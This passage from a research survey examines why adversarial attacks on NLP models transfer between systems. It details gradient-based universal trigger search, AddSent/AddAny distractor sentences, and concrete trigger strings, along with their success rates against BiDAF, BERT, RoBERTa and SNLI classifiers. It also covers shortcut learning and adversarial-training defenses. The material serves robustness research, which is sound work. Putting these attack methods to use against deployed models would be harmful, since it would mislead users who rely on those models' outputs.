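| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| BERT | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 26.7 |

Retraining recovers between 16 and 24 points. A filter that keeps only one copy's failures will include some questions on which that copy was unlucky, and other copies will answer some of these correctly. But the retrained copies still do very badly, so people had mostly found questions that are hard for any copy of the model. The questions were also somewhat harder for people, who scored between 74 and 79 F1 on the three sets.

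For questions written against RoBERTa, switching to another model made little more difference than retraining. BERT scored 28.9 on them, only about 2 points more than the new copies of RoBERTa. BERT scored much higher, 60.5, on questions written against BiDAF. Human writers seem to have found fewer quirks specific to a single trained copy than AddAny or AddCommon did. They could try only a few questions at a time, and each had to make sense to other people, which rules out most of the strings a program can try.

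### Searching with gradients

The trigger attack of Wallace and colleagues uses more access to the model than AddAny does, but each trigger must work on every question of a given type, while AddAny can build a new string for each question. The extra access should make the attack more dependent on one model, and the need to work on many inputs should make it less so.

The attacker first chooses a false answer, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions, and then looks for words to put around it. The search tries to minimise

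$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\big]$$

Here *t* is an input from the data 𝒯, *t<sub>adv</sub>* is the trigger placed in front of it, *f* is the model and *ỹ* is the false answer. The loss ℒ is small when the model gives a high probability to the start and end of the false answer. Averaging over many inputs makes the trigger input-agnostic.

The trigger starts out with the word "the" in every position around the false answer. To improve it, the attacker needs to know which word to change and what to change it to. Running the model on every possible replacement would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. The model represents each word as a vector. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the word now in position *i*, the gradient of the loss at *e<sub>i</sub>* shows how the loss changes when that vector moves slightly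 in any direction. The estimated change from putting in a word with vector *e′* is

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

Suppose word vectors have only two dimensions, the current word is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Replacing the word with one at (0, 1) moves the vector by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. Replacing it with one at (2, 0) moves the vector by (1, 0), so the estimate is +0.5. The attacker would try the first replacement rather than the second. The attacker can use the same gradient to score every word in the vocabulary, and all these multiplications together take less computing than one run of the model.

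This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line around the current word, so it can be inaccurate for words whose vectors are far away. Wallace and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist 20 words for each position, then measure the real loss. They also use beam search, which keeps several versions of the trigger at once. Going from left to right, they extend each of the five best versions with the 20 shortlisted words, run the model on the results and keep the five with the lowest loss. They repeat this on new batches of questions until the trigger stops improving. Beam search made the SQuAD triggers much more effective but hardly helped with simpler classification tasks.

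Restarting the search from different strings produced different triggers with similar losses. Many triggers therefore work about equally well on one model, and the search does not select for those that would also work on other models.

### The "when" and "where" triggers on other systems

Wallace and colleagues built the triggers on BiDAF using 2,000 questions held out from training. They tested the triggers on the development set against BiDAF and three systems not used in the search: QANet, a BiDAF with ELMo word vectors, and a BiDAF that builds word vectors from characters. An attack counted as a success only if the system returned exactly the false answer.

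The "when" trigger was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". The table also gives results for the false answer with no words around it, and for triggers tuned on two copies of BiDAF with different random starts. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Text in front of the passage | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "january 2014" alone | 28.6 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
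| "When" trigger, one BiDAF | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| "When" trigger, two BiDAFs | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| "new york" alone | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Where" trigger, one BiDAF | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| "Where" trigger, two BiDAFs | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

The "when" trigger has success rates of 18% to 31% on the other systems, but a date alone does nearly as well on two of them. The words added by the search raise the success rate by 15.4 points on BiDAF, 4.9 on the ELMo version and only 1.6 on QANet. For "where" questions, they add 29.8 points on BiDAF and 4 to 9 on the others. The systems share a tendency to pick a date when the question asks for one, which an attack can exploit without tuning, but much less of the gain from the gradient search carries over.

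Tuning the triggers on two copies of BiDAF has mixed effects. Both become less effective on the original copy, as expected if they rely less on its quirks. The "where" trigger improves from 5.9% to 30.7% on the ELMo version and somewhat on QANet, but gets slightly worse on the character version. The "when" trigger improves on QANet but gets worse on the ELMo version, where it is now less effective than the bare date. The two copies differ only in their random initialization, so tuning on both can reduce reliance on quirks of a single training run, but not on those that come from BiDAF's design.

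Some of the added words hinder transfer. Removing any word from a trigger made it less effective on BiDAF, but removing certain words made the triggers more effective on the ELMo version. The success rate of the "when" trigger rose from 31.4% to 42.8%, and that of the "where" trigger tuned on two copies rose from 30.7% to 51.3% when it was shortened to "where new york where where where". Wallace and colleagues conclude that the full triggers overfit BiDAF. However, they chose which words to remove by querying the ELMo version, so the short triggers are partly tuned on that model and their success is not purely due to transfer.

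The triggers' success also depends on their word order and their position in the passage. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around "january 2014" in the trigger tuned on two copies, its average success on BiDAF fell from 39.4% to 21.2%, less than the date alone achieves. Moving the trigger to the end of the passage reduced its success to 13.9%. The "where" trigger's success fell less, from 42.9% to 34.8% after shuffling and to 31.6% at the end of the passage.

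A cruder method, based on word counts instead of gradients, produced strings that did worse on BiDAF but sometimes better on other systems. Wallace and colleagues counted which words tend to appear near the answers to each type of question in SQuAD, and put random selections of the top ten around the false answer. The best "where" string succeeded only 19.9% of the time on BiDAF. But it succeeded 16.1% of the time on QANet, compared with 9.4% for the trigger tuned on one BiDAF model, and 21.5% on the ELMo version, compared with 5.9%. This comparison favours the cruder method, because they picked the best of 20 strings by its average success across all the systems.

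Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, later tested the triggers on BERT, whose F1 fell by 9.4 points on "when" questions and 8.3 on "where" questions. Wallace and colleagues do not report BiDAF's F1 under attack, but a minimum loss can be calculated from their success rates. BiDAF's ordinary F1 on "when" questions is 86.0, and with either trigger it gives the false answer to at least 39% of them. Those answers score close to zero, so its F1 can be at most about 61, a loss of about 25 points or more. BERT's loss on "when" questions is well under half of that. Some of this difference may reflect BERT's greater strength rather than the triggers' fit to BiDAF, and separating the two would require a trigger tuned on BERT.

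### Limits of transfer in other tasks

The same pattern appears outside reading comprehension. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) reports that text attacks lose much of their effect on a different model or dataset. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) finds that attacks built on several models transfer better than those built on one, and uses a search procedure to choose a small group of models that gives the best transfer.

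Attackers still face this problem with newer language models. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first released as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy found that triggers optimised on one language model transfer poorly and inconsistently to others. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) altered 574 maths problems so that DeepSeek V3 got them wrong, and the stronger DeepSeek R1 also got about 20% of these wrong. That figure overstates how well the attack transferred, because when the researchers checked the problems R1 got wrong, only 60% still had their original meaning.

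But some tuned attacks do transfer to other models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers tuned on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The same triggers lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier, originally over 91%, by between 14% and 51%. They also lowered the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on a different collection of reviews, by between 18% and 34%.

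### A tuned attack that carries over almost completely

The clearest counterexample comes from reading comprehension itself. In *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018) adapted AddAny to MovieQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about film plots with five possible answers each. They built two models that compare the plot with the question and each possible answer in the same way but combine the results differently. The convolutional model detects patterns in runs of up to five words, and the recurrent model processes the words in order.

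AddQA, the strongest version of the attack, searched for a ten-word string to reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. It could use common words, words from the question and words from the wrong answers. Blohm and colleagues ran it on 200 questions, then tested each kind of model on the strings tuned on the other kind. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine models of each kind.

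| Reader | Original plots | Strings tuned on the convolutional reader | Strings tuned on the recurrent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 76.87 | 13.61 | 21.50 |
| Recurrent | 81.11 | 22.06 | 23.22 |

Strings tuned on the recurrent reader did 88% as much damage to the convolutional reader as strings tuned on the convolutional reader itself. In the other direction the figure was 102%, so the transferred strings did slightly more damage than those tuned on the recurrent reader. On SQuAD, with the same kind of search, only 20% to 38% of the damage carried over between BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

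Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Blohm's two readers share most of their design, including the step that compares words, whereas BiDAF and Match-LSTM differ throughout. The search on MovieQA was also shorter, with two passes over the string instead of up to six, so it had less opportunity to fit one model's quirks. Finally, random guessing among five answers would score 20%, and three of the four attacked scores are already close to that, so the scores can't show much difference between attacks this strong.

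The words available to the search probably matter most. When Blohm and colleagues allowed only common words, the convolutional reader's accuracy fell by about 3 points. Adding the question's words increased the loss to about 19 points, and adding the words of the wrong answers increased it to 63. A string that contains much of a wrong answer makes that answer look better supported to any reader that relies on matching words, so the weakness the search found was not peculiar to the model it was tuned on.

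The results for BERT-style models on SQuAD fit this explanation. Aspillaga and colleagues tested BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on strings tuned on Match-LSTM and BiDAF. AddCommon strings, which contain only common words, lowered exact match by 0.4 to 3.2 points. AddAny strings, which can also contain the question's words, lowered it by 5.6 to 13.7 points. Aspillaga and colleagues call both attacks "very model-specific", but they did not tune either one on the BERT-style models, so their results don't measure how much of the possible damage carried over. Comparing the two attacks is more informative, because both come from the same search on the same older systems, and the one that can repeat the question does several times more harm to models that the search never queried.

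## The view that models learn the same shortcut from the same data

Systems that learn from examples tend to pick up whatever rule fits those examples most easily. For many SQuAD questions, an easy rule is to find a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, near words from the question. If this rule gives the right answer often enough, any system trained on SQuAD is likely to learn it, whatever its design. A sentence that fits the rule but doesn't answer the question could then fool all of these systems, and an attacker could write it without access to any of them.

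Researchers call such a rule a *shortcut*. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) attributes shortcuts to unintended correlations in the data, which let a model do well on a task without the skills the task is meant to test. This view fits the finding that AddAny strings, which can repeat the question's words, harm BERT-style models several times more than AddCommon strings do, even though the search never queried those models.

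If the view is right, the shortcut must give the correct answer to most of the training questions. Systems with different designs should develop the same weakness when they train on the same skewed questions, and the weakness should shrink when the shortcut no longer works on the training questions.

### How far the shortcut goes on SQuAD

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe the shortcut as a heuristic that selects an answer of the type the question asks for, with many of the question's words around it. One example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building took place at many palaces and churches, then lists some of them with dates, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but picking the date next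 to the church's name gives the same answer.

They then tested this heuristic by building systems around it. The simplest one mostly ignores word order. It scores each span of up to ten words by how well its word vectors fit the expected type of answer, and by how many question words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. Its F1 on SQuAD's development set was 56.2, against 51.0 for the logistic-regression baseline.

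A stronger system, FastQA, processes the passage with a recurrent network. Weissenborn and colleagues tested how much it helps to mark the passage words that also appear in the question. The mark for passage word *x<sub>j</sub>* is

$$\text{wiq}_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j \text{ appears in the question} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the mark, F1 was 58.2. Adding the mark, which is one extra number per word, raised F1 to 71.8, and a softer version that also counts similar words brought it to 74.9. The finished system scored 77.1 on the official test set, close to BiDAF's 77.3, although it has no layer that compares every passage word with every question word.

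Weissenborn and colleagues also read a sample of FastQA's answers and found that the heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. In one such mistake, FastQA gave the wrong date for Fresno's record low temperature, in a passage that also gives the date of the record high. The researchers conclude from the systems' similar scores that other systems probably learn mostly the same heuristic, but they examined only FastQA's answers.

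In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested BiDAF on SQuAD questions cut down to their opening words. Its F1 was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first. For one question, the word "When" was enough to find when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, because the passage contains only one date.

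They then looked for the sentence that shares the most words with the question, ignoring word endings and common words such as "the". This sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of SQuAD questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. Its F1 was 45.2 on the 15.7% of questions where the answer was in another sentence and BiDAF had scored zero when given just two words of the question. Part of that drop comes from how these questions were selected, since BiDAF had already failed on a shortened version of them. Still, matching words usually leads to the right sentence, and BiDAF does worse when it doesn't.

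BERT-base shows a similar gap. Its F1 is 87.94 on questions that share words with the passage and 67.11 on those that don't, according to *Look to the Right* (2022).

Other shortcuts work on other datasets. Sugawara and colleagues examined twelve datasets, including RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams. The sentence most similar to the question contained the answer to only 23.2% of RACE questions, and their baseline system did no better on those than on the others. In QAngaroo, whose questions are database entries with a blank to fill in, BiDAF did almost as well with only the first word of the question (47.5 F1) as with the whole question (49.3 F1).

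### Why some questions survive the attack

If a system chooses the sentence that best matches the question, AddSent should fail when the true sentence matches unusually well. Jia and Liang found this pattern when they took questions that a system had answered exactly right before the attack and compared those it still answered correctly with those it now got wrong. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The other three systems they examined showed the same tendency, which also held for shorter and longer sequences.

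The earlier finding that systems are fooled less often on short questions fits the same explanation. A short question makes the fake sentence a weaker match, just as a shared four-word sequence makes the true sentence a stronger one. In both cases the system can answer correctly by using the shortcut, so a correct answer under attack doesn't show that it understood the passage.

However, the match doesn't depend only on counting identical words. Sugawara and colleagues also analysed the released AddSent file. For 65.7% of its items, the sentence with the correct answer still shared the most words with the question, even though most of the passages had an added sentence. A program that only counted shared words would have chosen that sentence. BiDAF's F1 on these items was only 58.2, but it rose to 81.1 when the researchers removed all the other sentences.

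One likely reason AddSent fools BiDAF is that the model compares word vectors instead of spellings. AddSent replaces names with close neighbours in GloVe, the collection of word vectors BiDAF uses, so "NBC" may match "ABC" almost as well as "ABC" itself. If so, the shared weakness comes partly from the text used to make the vectors, not only from SQuAD's questions.

The added sentence also gives the system another possible answer of the right type. When Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 23.3% of the easy SQuAD questions and 10.0% of the hard ones had only one plausible candidate answer. In the AddSent file, the figures were 6.7% and 3.3%. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a system can often rely on the answer's type in ordinary SQuAD but not after the attack.

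### What happens when the training questions change

The evidence so far shows that the shortcut works on SQuAD and that systems behave as if they use it. Showing that the training questions cause this behaviour requires an experiment that changes the questions and keeps the system the same.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, did this with paired versions of SQuAD questions. A shortcut solves one version of each pair, while the other requires the system to recognise a paraphrase. They built two datasets:

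- To test matching by answer type, they reworded questions by translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The challenging version keeps the whole passage. The shortcut version leaves out sentences with other answers of the right type, so a "who" question may have only one person to choose from.
- To test matching by words, they reworded the sentence containing the answer. The challenging version has only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut version also has the original one, which shares most of the question's words.

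Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures in which 0% to 90% of the questions were shortcut versions. On the challenging questions in the answer-type dataset, BiDAF scored 69 after training only on challenging questions and 55 when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. BERT scored higher overall but declined in the same way. Both models also declined this way on the word-matching dataset.

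One question asks when Luther graduated, and the passage says he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF answered 1506 when trained only on challenging questions. When more than 70% of its training questions had shortcuts, it still searched for a date but no longer linked "graduate" to receiving a degree.

Lai and colleagues also examined why models learn the shortcut so readily. In the answer-type dataset, BERT needed 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90 on the shortcut versions and 350 steps on the challenging ones. They then masked part of BERT's last layer to limit how much information it could use. BERT could reach an F1 of 91 on the shortcut versions with 96 units of that layer, but it needed 384 units for the challenging ones.

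In mixed training, both models improved first on the shortcut questions. Training changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors fastest, so the model learns the easier rule first. When that rule is enough to answer 90% of the questions, the few remaining errors do little to make the model learn anything harder. With only 10% shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's scores on the two versions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24.

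Even the BiDAF model trained mostly on shortcut questions kept an F1 of 55 on challenging questions, so it had not lost the harder skill entirely. Lai and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found that 6 of 36 answerable challenging questions did not require paraphrasing, though they were meant to.

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether different systems learn the same shortcut from the same data. They trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. For comparison, they also trained each model on a random sample of SQuAD of the same size. The table gives F1 on the development set.

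| Training questions | Test questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | All | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| First-sentence answers only | All | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| First-sentence answers only | Answer in first sentence | 72.9 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| First-sentence answers only | Answer elsewhere | 4.3 | 12.1 | 16.8 |

All three models learned to look for answers almost exclusively in the first sentence. BERT and XLNet had been pretrained on large amounts of general text, but this protected them only slightly. XLNet did best, probably in part because it represents word positions relative to each other. Anyone who knew how the training questions had been selected could have predicted that all three models would fail, without querying any of them.

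This skew is far more extreme than anything in SQuAD itself, where BERT scores about the same whether the answer is in the first sentence or a later one. The experiment shows that shared data can be enough to give different model designs the same weakness, but not how much of AddSent's effect comes from shared data.

### One word that fools three classifiers

Wallace and colleagues found a more extreme case in a different task. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

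Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of gradient search as in their SQuAD attack, but looked for a single word to put in front of every hypothesis. They searched with two classifiers, ESIM and DA, and tested the words on a third, a version of DA with ELMo word vectors. The table shows each classifier's percentage accuracy on pairs whose correct label is entailment.

| Classifier | No added word | "nobody" | "never" | "championship" |
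|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 89.49 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| DA | 89.46 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| DA with ELMo (not used in the search) | 90.88 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

DA labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added before the hypothesis. On average, the five best words reduced the ELMo version's accuracy slightly more than that of the two classifiers used in the search. The SQuAD triggers tuned on BiDAF were usually much less effective against other systems.

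To find out whether the words came from patterns in the dataset, Wallace and colleagues calculated how strongly each word is associated with each label. They used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}$$

The value is zero if a word is no more common with one label than chance predicts. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word are. The fraction is then 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7, and its logarithm is about 1. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and most of the other words that pushed classifiers towards "contradiction" or "neutral" were above the 97th percentile for that label.

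Wallace and colleagues added words with some of the highest values for contradiction to the start of hypotheses that the premise entails. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This attack is model-agnostic because choosing the words requires the training data but no model, though Wallace and colleagues give results only for DA.

The attack worked much less well on pairs whose correct label is contradiction. The best words lowered accuracy on these pairs by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 19 for the ELMo version. Wallace and colleagues suspect that classifiers choose "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word can't increase this overlap for every pair, so an input-agnostic trigger can't exploit that shortcut. AddSent can exploit a similar shortcut on SQuAD because it writes a new sentence for each question.

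The 2026 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* repeated the SNLI attack and compared it with simpler ways of choosing the word. Its gradient search found "mars", which lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.1%. A "random" attack found "sisters", which lowered it to 0.6%. The label "random" is misleading because the method samples words at random but then picks among them by how much they increase the model's error. The word "except" is a better comparison because the researchers chose it by intuition, after trying at most two options. It lowered accuracy to 5.1%, which made it nearly as harmful as the word found by gradient search.

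The same paper reports results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On positive reviews, adding the randomly sampled words "pointless sooooo lifeless" lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 11.3%, close to the 8.6% achieved by gradient search. On negative reviews, the gap was wider, with accuracy falling to 20.3% under random sampling and 9.3% under gradient search. These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the SNLI results, because calling a film pointless and lifeless does make a review more negative. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding words that express an opinion.

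### Where word associations fall short on SQuAD

Wallace and colleagues compared their SQuAD triggers with the words that tend to occur within four words of each type of answer. "Because" ranked highest before the answers to "why" questions, and it appears in their "why" trigger. But their "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs in the four words before the answer to a "who" question in SQuAD.

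Wallace and colleagues built strings from such words. The one for "where" questions did fairly well, but the best one for "why" questions failed every time on all four systems tested. The researchers conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

The type of the answer explains more. When "los angeles" replaced "new york" in the "where" trigger, with the other words unchanged, BiDAF returned the new false answer 49.2% of the time, slightly more often than the old one. With every question cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on all "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96.0% of "why" questions.

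When BiDAF was given the full question, the triggers failed more than half the time. The other words in the question must therefore have helped it find the right answer, probably by matching words in the passage. A trigger has to work on every question of its type, so it can't copy those words. It satisfies the heuristic's condition on answer type but can only partly satisfy the condition on matching words.

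### Training on the attack

If the shortcut comes from the training questions, adding questions on which it fails should make a system more robust. Jia and Liang tested this with BiDAF. They ran AddSent on the SQuAD training set without its crowdworker steps, then trained one copy of the model on the original and altered passages and a control copy on the original passages alone. The table gives each copy's F1 on three kinds of test passages.

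| Training | Original passages | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| With AddSent examples | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

Retraining seems to have almost eliminated the weakness, except against AddSentMod (the last column). AddSentMod makes the same kind of sentence as AddSent, but puts it at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". These changes would not make the questions harder for people, but the retrained BiDAF did nearly as badly as the control. Jia and Liang infer that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

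AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and its fake answers, so it can't show which of them the retrained system had learned to recognise. Wang and Bansal tested the change of position on its own, using the version of BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo vectors. After training on AddSent examples, the system scored 79.55 on AddSent. Moving the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph lowered the score to 51.96, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it to 46.85. Position therefore accounts for about 28 of the 33 points lost.

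Wang and Bansal then made the training examples more varied with a method called AddSentDiverse. It puts the added sentence at a random place in the passage. It also picks the fake answer at random from answers of the same type in the SQuAD training set, instead of using one fixed answer for each type. In both versions of the training, altered examples made up 20% of the data.

| Test passages | Original training | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
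|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (sentence at the end) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Sentence at the beginning | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Sentence at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The varied examples raised the score to about 77 on every version of the attack. Further tests confirmed that a fixed position in training had been the main problem. A model trained with the sentence always at the beginning scored 79.81 when the test sentence was also at the beginning and 60.22 when it was at the end. Fixed fake answers mattered less, lowering the score by about 4 points when the test used different ones.

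Wang and Bansal also gave the model WordNet's information about synonyms and antonyms. They argue that this helps only when the training examples are also altered, because training on ordinary SQuAD questions does too little to make the model use it. Their AddSent scores don't clearly support this claim. The extra information raised F1 by about 2 points in both cases, from 42.45 to 44.60 with ordinary training and from 76.95 to 78.91 with altered examples. It did help the retrained model recover the point it had lost on the original passages.

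Every altered test passage in the table still contains the same kind of sentence, which restates the question with changed words and gives a false answer. A model could do well either by comparing the names and dates in that sentence with those in the question or by treating any sentence that looks like a rewritten question as false. A test to distinguish these two strategies would need an added sentence that resembles the question and gives the right answer.

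### Rejecting the right answer

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) ran such a test on RACE, whose questions have four options. Its version of AddSent inserts two texts at random places in the passage, each combining an altered question with one of the wrong options. The position and the false answer therefore both vary, as in AddSentDiverse.

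RoBERTa scored 62.3% on the altered passages after ordinary training and 88.0% after training that included altered examples. The second figure is suspiciously high, since the retrained model scored only 82.1% on the original passages. The insertions seem to have helped it find the answer.

Si and colleagues then inserted the unchanged question followed by the correct option. This should make the task easier, and RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 95.8%. The retrained model scored 19.7%, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Another copy, trained on four kinds of attack, scored 11.3%. The last two models had apparently learned to treat an option in an inserted sentence as wrong, even when it was correct.

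After retraining, RoBERTa did not accept the correct insertion, so it had not learned to check whether a sentence is really about the question. It seems instead to have switched from favoring sentences that match the question to avoiding them. Wang and Bansal did not run a similar test, so their model's scores of about 77 could reflect better reading, a similar avoidance of matching sentences, or both. Varying the position and the fake answers removes two clues to the attack, but a close resemblance to the question can remain as a third.

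Training on AddSent also did not reduce a related weakness. Another of Si and colleagues' attacks exploits a model's tendency to match text by replacing the wrong options with phrases from the passage. RoBERTa scored 48.8% on this attack after ordinary training and 47.0% after training on AddSent. If training on AddSent had made the model rely less on matching, its score should have risen.

The reverse worked better, with training on the extracted phrases raising RoBERTa's score on AddSent from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that this training made the model rely less on matching text. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to reject any option it finds word for word in the passage. Correct answers in RACE rarely appear that way, while the extracted phrases and the wrong options that AddSent inserts always do, so a model that followed this rule would do well on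 both attacks. Si and colleagues did not give this model the test with the correct answer inserted, which could have shown which explanation is right.

They did find that the new options contain clues to the right answer. They trained and tested RoBERTa on the options without the passage or the question. It chose correctly 39.8% of the time with the original options, 73.8% with the extracted phrases and 83.7% with wrong options written by a language model. A high score after retraining on these attacks can therefore come partly from recognising how the wrong options were made.

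### Removing a shortcut without showing the attack

Ko and colleagues tried another approach on the models that had learned to look only in the first sentence. Their method shows the model no altered passages. During training, it combines the model's predictions with a separate estimate based only on position:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(X)\, \log b_i\big)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability that the answer starts (or ends) at word *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>* is an estimate from the training data of how likely that position is, and *g(X)* is a weight the model learns for each example. Since *b<sub>i</sub>* already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to favour it too, and has to improve its predictions in other ways. At test time, Ko and colleagues drop *b<sub>i</sub>* and use only *p<sub>i</sub>*.

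All three models were still trained only on questions with answers in the first sentence. Yet on questions with answers elsewhere, BERT's F1 rose from 12.1 to 79.8, XLNet's from 16.8 to 77.7 and BiDAF's from 4.3 to 60.8. On questions with answers in the first sentence, BERT lost less than a point, while the other two lost 5 to 6 points. BERT's gain depended on the learned weight. When Ko and colleagues fixed the weight at 1, BERT's F1 on answers elsewhere reached only 18.7.

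Unlike retraining on AddSent, this method can't teach a model to recognise an attack, because the training data contains none. But it requires researchers to know the shortcut in advance and to describe it well enough to calculate *b<sub>i</sub>*. That is easy for position, which has nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. Shared words are harder because they are often real evidence that a sentence answers the question. A model that learns to give them too little weight can reject the correct answer, as RoBERTa did.

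## The view that models come to represent their inputs alike

Besides shortcuts that a person can state, such as "pick a date near the question's words", models may share weaknesses that nobody can put into words. On this view, separately trained models come to rely on much the same *features*, quantities that a model computes from its input and uses to choose its output. An input that exploits those features in one model will then often exploit them in another, even if it looks harmless or meaningless to people.

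Models learn their features in training, so this view overlaps with the view that models learn the same shortcuts from the same data. But the two views make different predictions. If a weakness comes from the peculiarities of one dataset, a model trained on different data should not have it. If models learn the same features because those features are useful for the task, they should share weaknesses even when they have no training examples in common. And two models that use different features should fail differently, even if they learned from the same examples.

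### The linear case

The idea is easiest to follow in a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their account of attacks on this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let *x* be the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and *w* the weights. The model gives one label if the score *w·x* is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding a change *η* to the input changes the score by *w·η*.

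Suppose an attacker knows only model 1 and can move the input a distance *e*. The move that lowers model 1's score most points directly against its weight vector *w*<sub>1</sub>:

$$\eta = -e\,\frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}$$

The same move changes model 2's score by

$$w_2 \cdot \eta = -e\,\|w_2\| \cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between the two weight vectors and ‖*w*<sub>2</sub>‖ is the length of model 2's. An attack built on model 2 itself would lower its score by *e*‖*w*<sub>2</sub>‖. The cosine is therefore the share of damage carried over, measured on the model's internal score instead of F1.

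If model 2 scores an input at 1.5 and its weight vector has length 4, an attack built on model 2 that moves the input by 0.5 lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, and changes the label. The effect of an equally large move built on model 1 depends on the angle between the two models' weight vectors. At 20°, the cosine is 0.94, so the attack lowers model 2's score by 1.88, to −0.38, which also changes the label. At 80°, the cosine is 0.17, so the score falls only to 1.15 and the label stays the same. To change it, the attacker would have to move the input about 2.2, more than four times as far. Beyond 90°, the attack would raise model 2's score.

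Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to 90° apart. In *n* dimensions, the average size of the cosine between them is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 0.03 for an image of 784 pixels. Even a cosine of 0.3 would therefore suggest that two models had learned something in common. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models learn similar weights from different samples, because learning that generalises has to depend little on the particular sample. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic-regression models that learned to tell 3s from 7s using different subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two models' weights were similar, so similar changes fool both.

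Many neural networks behave almost linearly for small changes to an input, with the gradient in place of the weight vector. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the gradients of models that distinguish 8s from 9s. The higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the more similar the changes that worked best against each. The damage also depended on the size of the target's gradients, which corresponds to ‖*w*<sub>2</sub>‖ in the formula.

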